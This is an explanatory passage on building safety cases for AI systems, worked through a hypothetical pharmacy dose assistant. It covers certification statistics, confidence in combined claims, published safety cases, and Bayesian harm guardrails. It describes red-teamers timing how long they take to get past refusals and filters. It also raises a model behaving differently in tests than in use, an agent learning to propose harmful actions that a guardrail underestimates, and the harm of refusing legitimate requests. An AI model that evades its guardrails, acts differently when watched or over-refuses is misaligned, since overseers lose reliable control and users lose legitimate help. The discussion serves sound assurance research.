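Ten wrong answers among 70,000 is a selective risk of one in 7,000. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 21,000 released answers with no errors to certify this limit with 95% confidence. At 70% coverage, that takes about 30,000 questions, which the pharmacy receives in nearly four months. If the developer fixes the threshold in advance, it can label only the 21,000 released answers rather than all 30,000.

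An assistant that only just meets the limit will probably fail this test. If it makes five errors a year, the test will contain 1.5 errors on average, and the assistant will have a 22% chance of passing. An assistant that makes one error a year has a 74% chance. Choosing among several thresholds, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes, can require more error-free answers.

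A representative test of 30,000 questions would trigger the misconception about 15 times, which would almost certainly reveal it unless the answer key contained the same mistake. This could happen if the developer took the key from the text that misled the assistant, or asked another language model to write it.

The labels also have to be more reliable than the assistant. If the pharmacists who write the answer key make mistakes on 0.2% of questions, the key for 21,000 released answers would contain about 42 mistakes, although the test allows no errors. A second pharmacist could correct most of the key's mistakes by reviewing every disagreement between the key and the assistant.

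### Errors on the declined questions

The gate declines 30,000 questions a year. If pharmacists get 0.2% of these wrong, they make 60 errors, six times as many as the assistant may release. To judge whether the arrangement is an improvement, the developer also needs to know how often pharmacists would err on the 70,000 questions that the assistant answers. Suppose it is 0.1%:

| Arrangement | Assistant's errors | Pharmacists' errors | Total |
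|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists answer everything | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Assistant meets its limit | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Misconception passes the gate | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Assistant answers everything | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

With the misconception, the assistant exceeds its limit but still reduces total errors from 130 to 110. The same system can therefore fail a safety case that requires at most ten wrong answers and pass one that requires fewer errors than pharmacists make alone. The weaker requirement may be reasonable, but whether the system meets it depends on the pharmacists' assumed error rate of 0.1%. If a study of 10,000 pharmacists' answers found ten errors, the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At 0.05%, pharmacists would make only 35 errors on the 70,000 questions, and using the assistant would increase total errors.

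Workload can change these figures. At five minutes each, the declined questions take pharmacists 2,500 hours a year. If several new drugs come into use and coverage falls to 60%, that rises to more than 3,300 hours. If pharmacists have to hurry and their error rate on the 40,000 declined questions rises to 0.4%, they make 160 errors, more than they made before they had the assistant.

A manager may respond by lowering the threshold. If this raises coverage from 70% to 80%, the assistant answers 10,000 more questions a year. The original certificate does not cover these answers, because the gate withheld such answers when the developer tested it. The safety case should therefore name the person who can change the threshold and require a new certificate before any change.

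### How much confidence seven claims allow

All seven claims have to hold, so small doubts about each add up. Barrett and colleagues studied this problem using Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and challenging safety cases. In a small part of a case about AI and cyberattacks, seven components all had to be true, and 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each.

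The same arithmetic applies to the seven claims about the drug-dose assistant. If the developer is 95% confident in each and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Even if they aren't independent, the chance is at least 65%, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 7 × 5% = 35%. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly state that this second method also assumes independence.

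If we treat statistical confidence as a degree of belief, a certificate with 95% confidence therefore uses up the whole allowance for doubt by itself. Certifying the error rate with 99.3% confidence would take about 34,500 error-free released answers, from 49,000 labelled questions. That much labelling is expensive but possible. It is much harder to see what evidence could make anyone 99.3% sure that no future manager will lower the threshold without a test.

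These numbers are most useful for finding the weakest claim. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against relying on the absolute values. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one positively. Multiplying the numbers also makes a more detailed case look worse, because each extra claim lowers the result even if it makes the argument clearer. Independent evidence for the same claim can instead raise confidence, for instance if a test and a separate audit use different questions and graders.

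Assurance 2.0 also has a non-numerical rule that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it concerns, and any claim that rests on that one, without support. If a reviewer asks whether the answer key shares the assistant's misconceptions and nobody has checked, the developer cannot claim that the assistant makes at most ten errors a year, even if it made none in testing.

Developers have an interest in a favourable conclusion, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing people inside and outside the company to look for defeaters. Such checks seem to be rare in AI safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim.

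### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the drug-dose assistant had to meet a selective risk limit of one in a billion, certifying it by testing would take three billion error-free answers. At 70,000 released answers a year, that is about 43,000 years of use. Navaie treats the aviation target as an analogy and does not propose it for AI alignment, which lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failures and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful. Navaie concludes that evidence should become stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

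Navaie also argues that no finite set of tests can cover the practically unlimited inputs of a general-purpose system. A gate can reduce this problem by limiting what the system may release. If the assistant can release only entries from a table of approved doses, pharmacists can check every entry. The main remaining risk is that the assistant matches a question to the wrong entry, which is easier to study than every possible mistake in a free-text answer.

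Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism, that safety cases for the most advanced AI systems concentrate on the decision to deploy and rely too heavily on not finding problems in a finished system. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case should begin with a list of hazards at the start of development and continue until the system goes out of use.

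In the traditional approach they describe, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally record the remaining risk and who accepts it. For the drug-dose assistant, the developer might eliminate one hazard by excluding chemotherapy questions from the start. A gate on the remaining questions reduces the likelihood of harm, and limiting how much of a drug the pharmacy can dispense at once reduces its severity. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a developer must keep reducing them until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer who met the limit of ten errors could still have to add the dose table if the table was cheap and would prevent five of those errors.

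Testing is still necessary despite the criticism, because a good development process cannot show whether a particular confidence score lets one misconception in 2,000 through.

### Published examples

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, for the machine-learning part of an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The brake runs in a simulator and relies partly on a detector of images unlike the training data. The safety case was large even for a very limited set of driving conditions, and the process they followed called for 34 pieces of evidence. They found that simulated training data was particularly weak for examples *without* a pedestrian. This matters for the detector too, because real streets contain many objects that a simulator does not. The case excludes deliberate attacks, so it does not support claims about adversaries.

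*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable patterns, including one for systems that keep changing. It requires the developer to compare each new version with the previous one, check that safety measurements stay within preset limits, and record who approved the update. If the developer treats a new abstention threshold as an update, the claim about coverage needs the same procedure. The paper also describes a safety argument based on a model's own tendency to refuse. Its example relies on refusals in tested scenarios, so the range of those scenarios limits how strong the argument can be.

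Lee and colleagues also give a pattern for comparing a system with the process it replaces, which suits the claim that the assistant makes fewer errors than pharmacists alone. They apply it to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two people. They conclude that the new process is no worse and that its inconsistency is below the 5% limit.

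The evidence is weaker than this suggests. If inconsistency means the share of bids on which reviewers disagreed, the two processes differed by less than one bid, and the 95% upper bound on disagreement with the AI system would be slightly above 5%. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is correct, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. The pharmacist case avoids this problem only because most dose questions have a right answer that someone can look up.

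*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could make a safety case that relies partly on refusals. The developer's AI model is capable of helping someone cause large-scale harm, but it refuses, and filters block harmful requests and replies. Attackers can keep trying after a refusal, so a fixed refusal rate would be a poor measure of risk. The developer therefore pays a team to get round the safeguards and records how long each member takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. A risk model then converts these times into an estimate of risk, using estimates of how long attackers would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.

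The top-level claim is that the assistant keeps the added risk below a threshold. Clymer and colleagues support it with three main claims:

- The assistant can add to this kind of risk only by helping inexperienced attackers along one specified route.
- If the safeguards and the developer's procedures stay in place, the added risk along that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will remain in place and effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

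The supporting claims contain many of the assumptions that could defeat the case if they are false. The test requests have to represent what attackers would ask, the testers have to be more skilled than the attackers, and the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. The developer also has to forecast risk a month ahead and promise to correct a rising risk within that month. In the pharmacy, the developer might similarly promise to withdraw answers about a drug within a set time after an audit finds an error.

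A safety case that measures only added misuse risk requires little of the fallback used when the assistant refuses. A refused attacker still has the means they had before, and the comparison already includes that risk. But refusing legitimate requests can also do harm, for instance when a doctor needs information about a poison, and this kind of case does not count that harm.

### Blocking actions by their estimated harm

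Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk of deploying a system as a whole. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the probability of harm before each action and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate comes from a set of theories about how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts what the system observes.

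A simple guardrail that averages the theories' predictions of harm, weighted by their current probabilities, can miss a serious risk. Suppose two theories, with probabilities of 60% and 39%, both give an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a third, with a probability of 1%, puts the chance at 50%. The average is 0.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action, even though the real risk is 50% if the third theory is true.

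The cautious version works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Take the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.
4. Block the action if that number is above the limit.

In the example, setting α to 5% excludes the third theory, so the guardrail allows the action, but setting α to 0.5% keeps that theory, so the guardrail blocks the action.

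Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is on the list, the highest predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the real probability. The proof works because observations are unlikely to greatly lower the probability of the theory that generated them. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

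The guarantee can require extreme caution. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options and "exploded" if a reward was too high. The experiment started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.005%. At very low values of α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. At high values, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often exploded. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average.

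Risk also accumulates over a task. In the experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit would carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the original list and that the system can calculate the probabilities. Both assumptions are very hard to meet in real problems. Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to avoid excessive caution, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a system can predict. A trained network would also make estimation errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. A stricter limit alone cannot solve these problems, because the agent may find harmful actions for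 which the estimate is close to zero.

A guardrail also needs a fallback for when it blocks an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that the system could then hand over to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits. It presents the guardrail as a use for "Scientist AI", a proposed system that predicts events without pursuing goals of its own.

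*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal and changes the rule for blocking. Its guardrail withholds an output if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it exceed those from abstaining by too much. This accounts for cases in which abstaining is dangerous. But a difference in log-odds reflects relative risk, so raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%. A developer who wants to prevent the most harm overall would care much more about the second increase.

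Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. That chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training performance, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that the share should be small because a harmful plan would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that the factor should be small because their proposed training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The theorem gives no numerical guarantee until someone can put numbers on both quantities.

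The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, nor does it cover misuse or hostile queries. An assistant that had learned the wrong dose from misleading text would be making such an honest mistake, so the theorem would not help the pharmacist case meet its limit. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety system that also needs independent checks and operational controls. For the drug-dose assistant, these would include the dose table, the audits and the pharmacists who answer the questions it declines.
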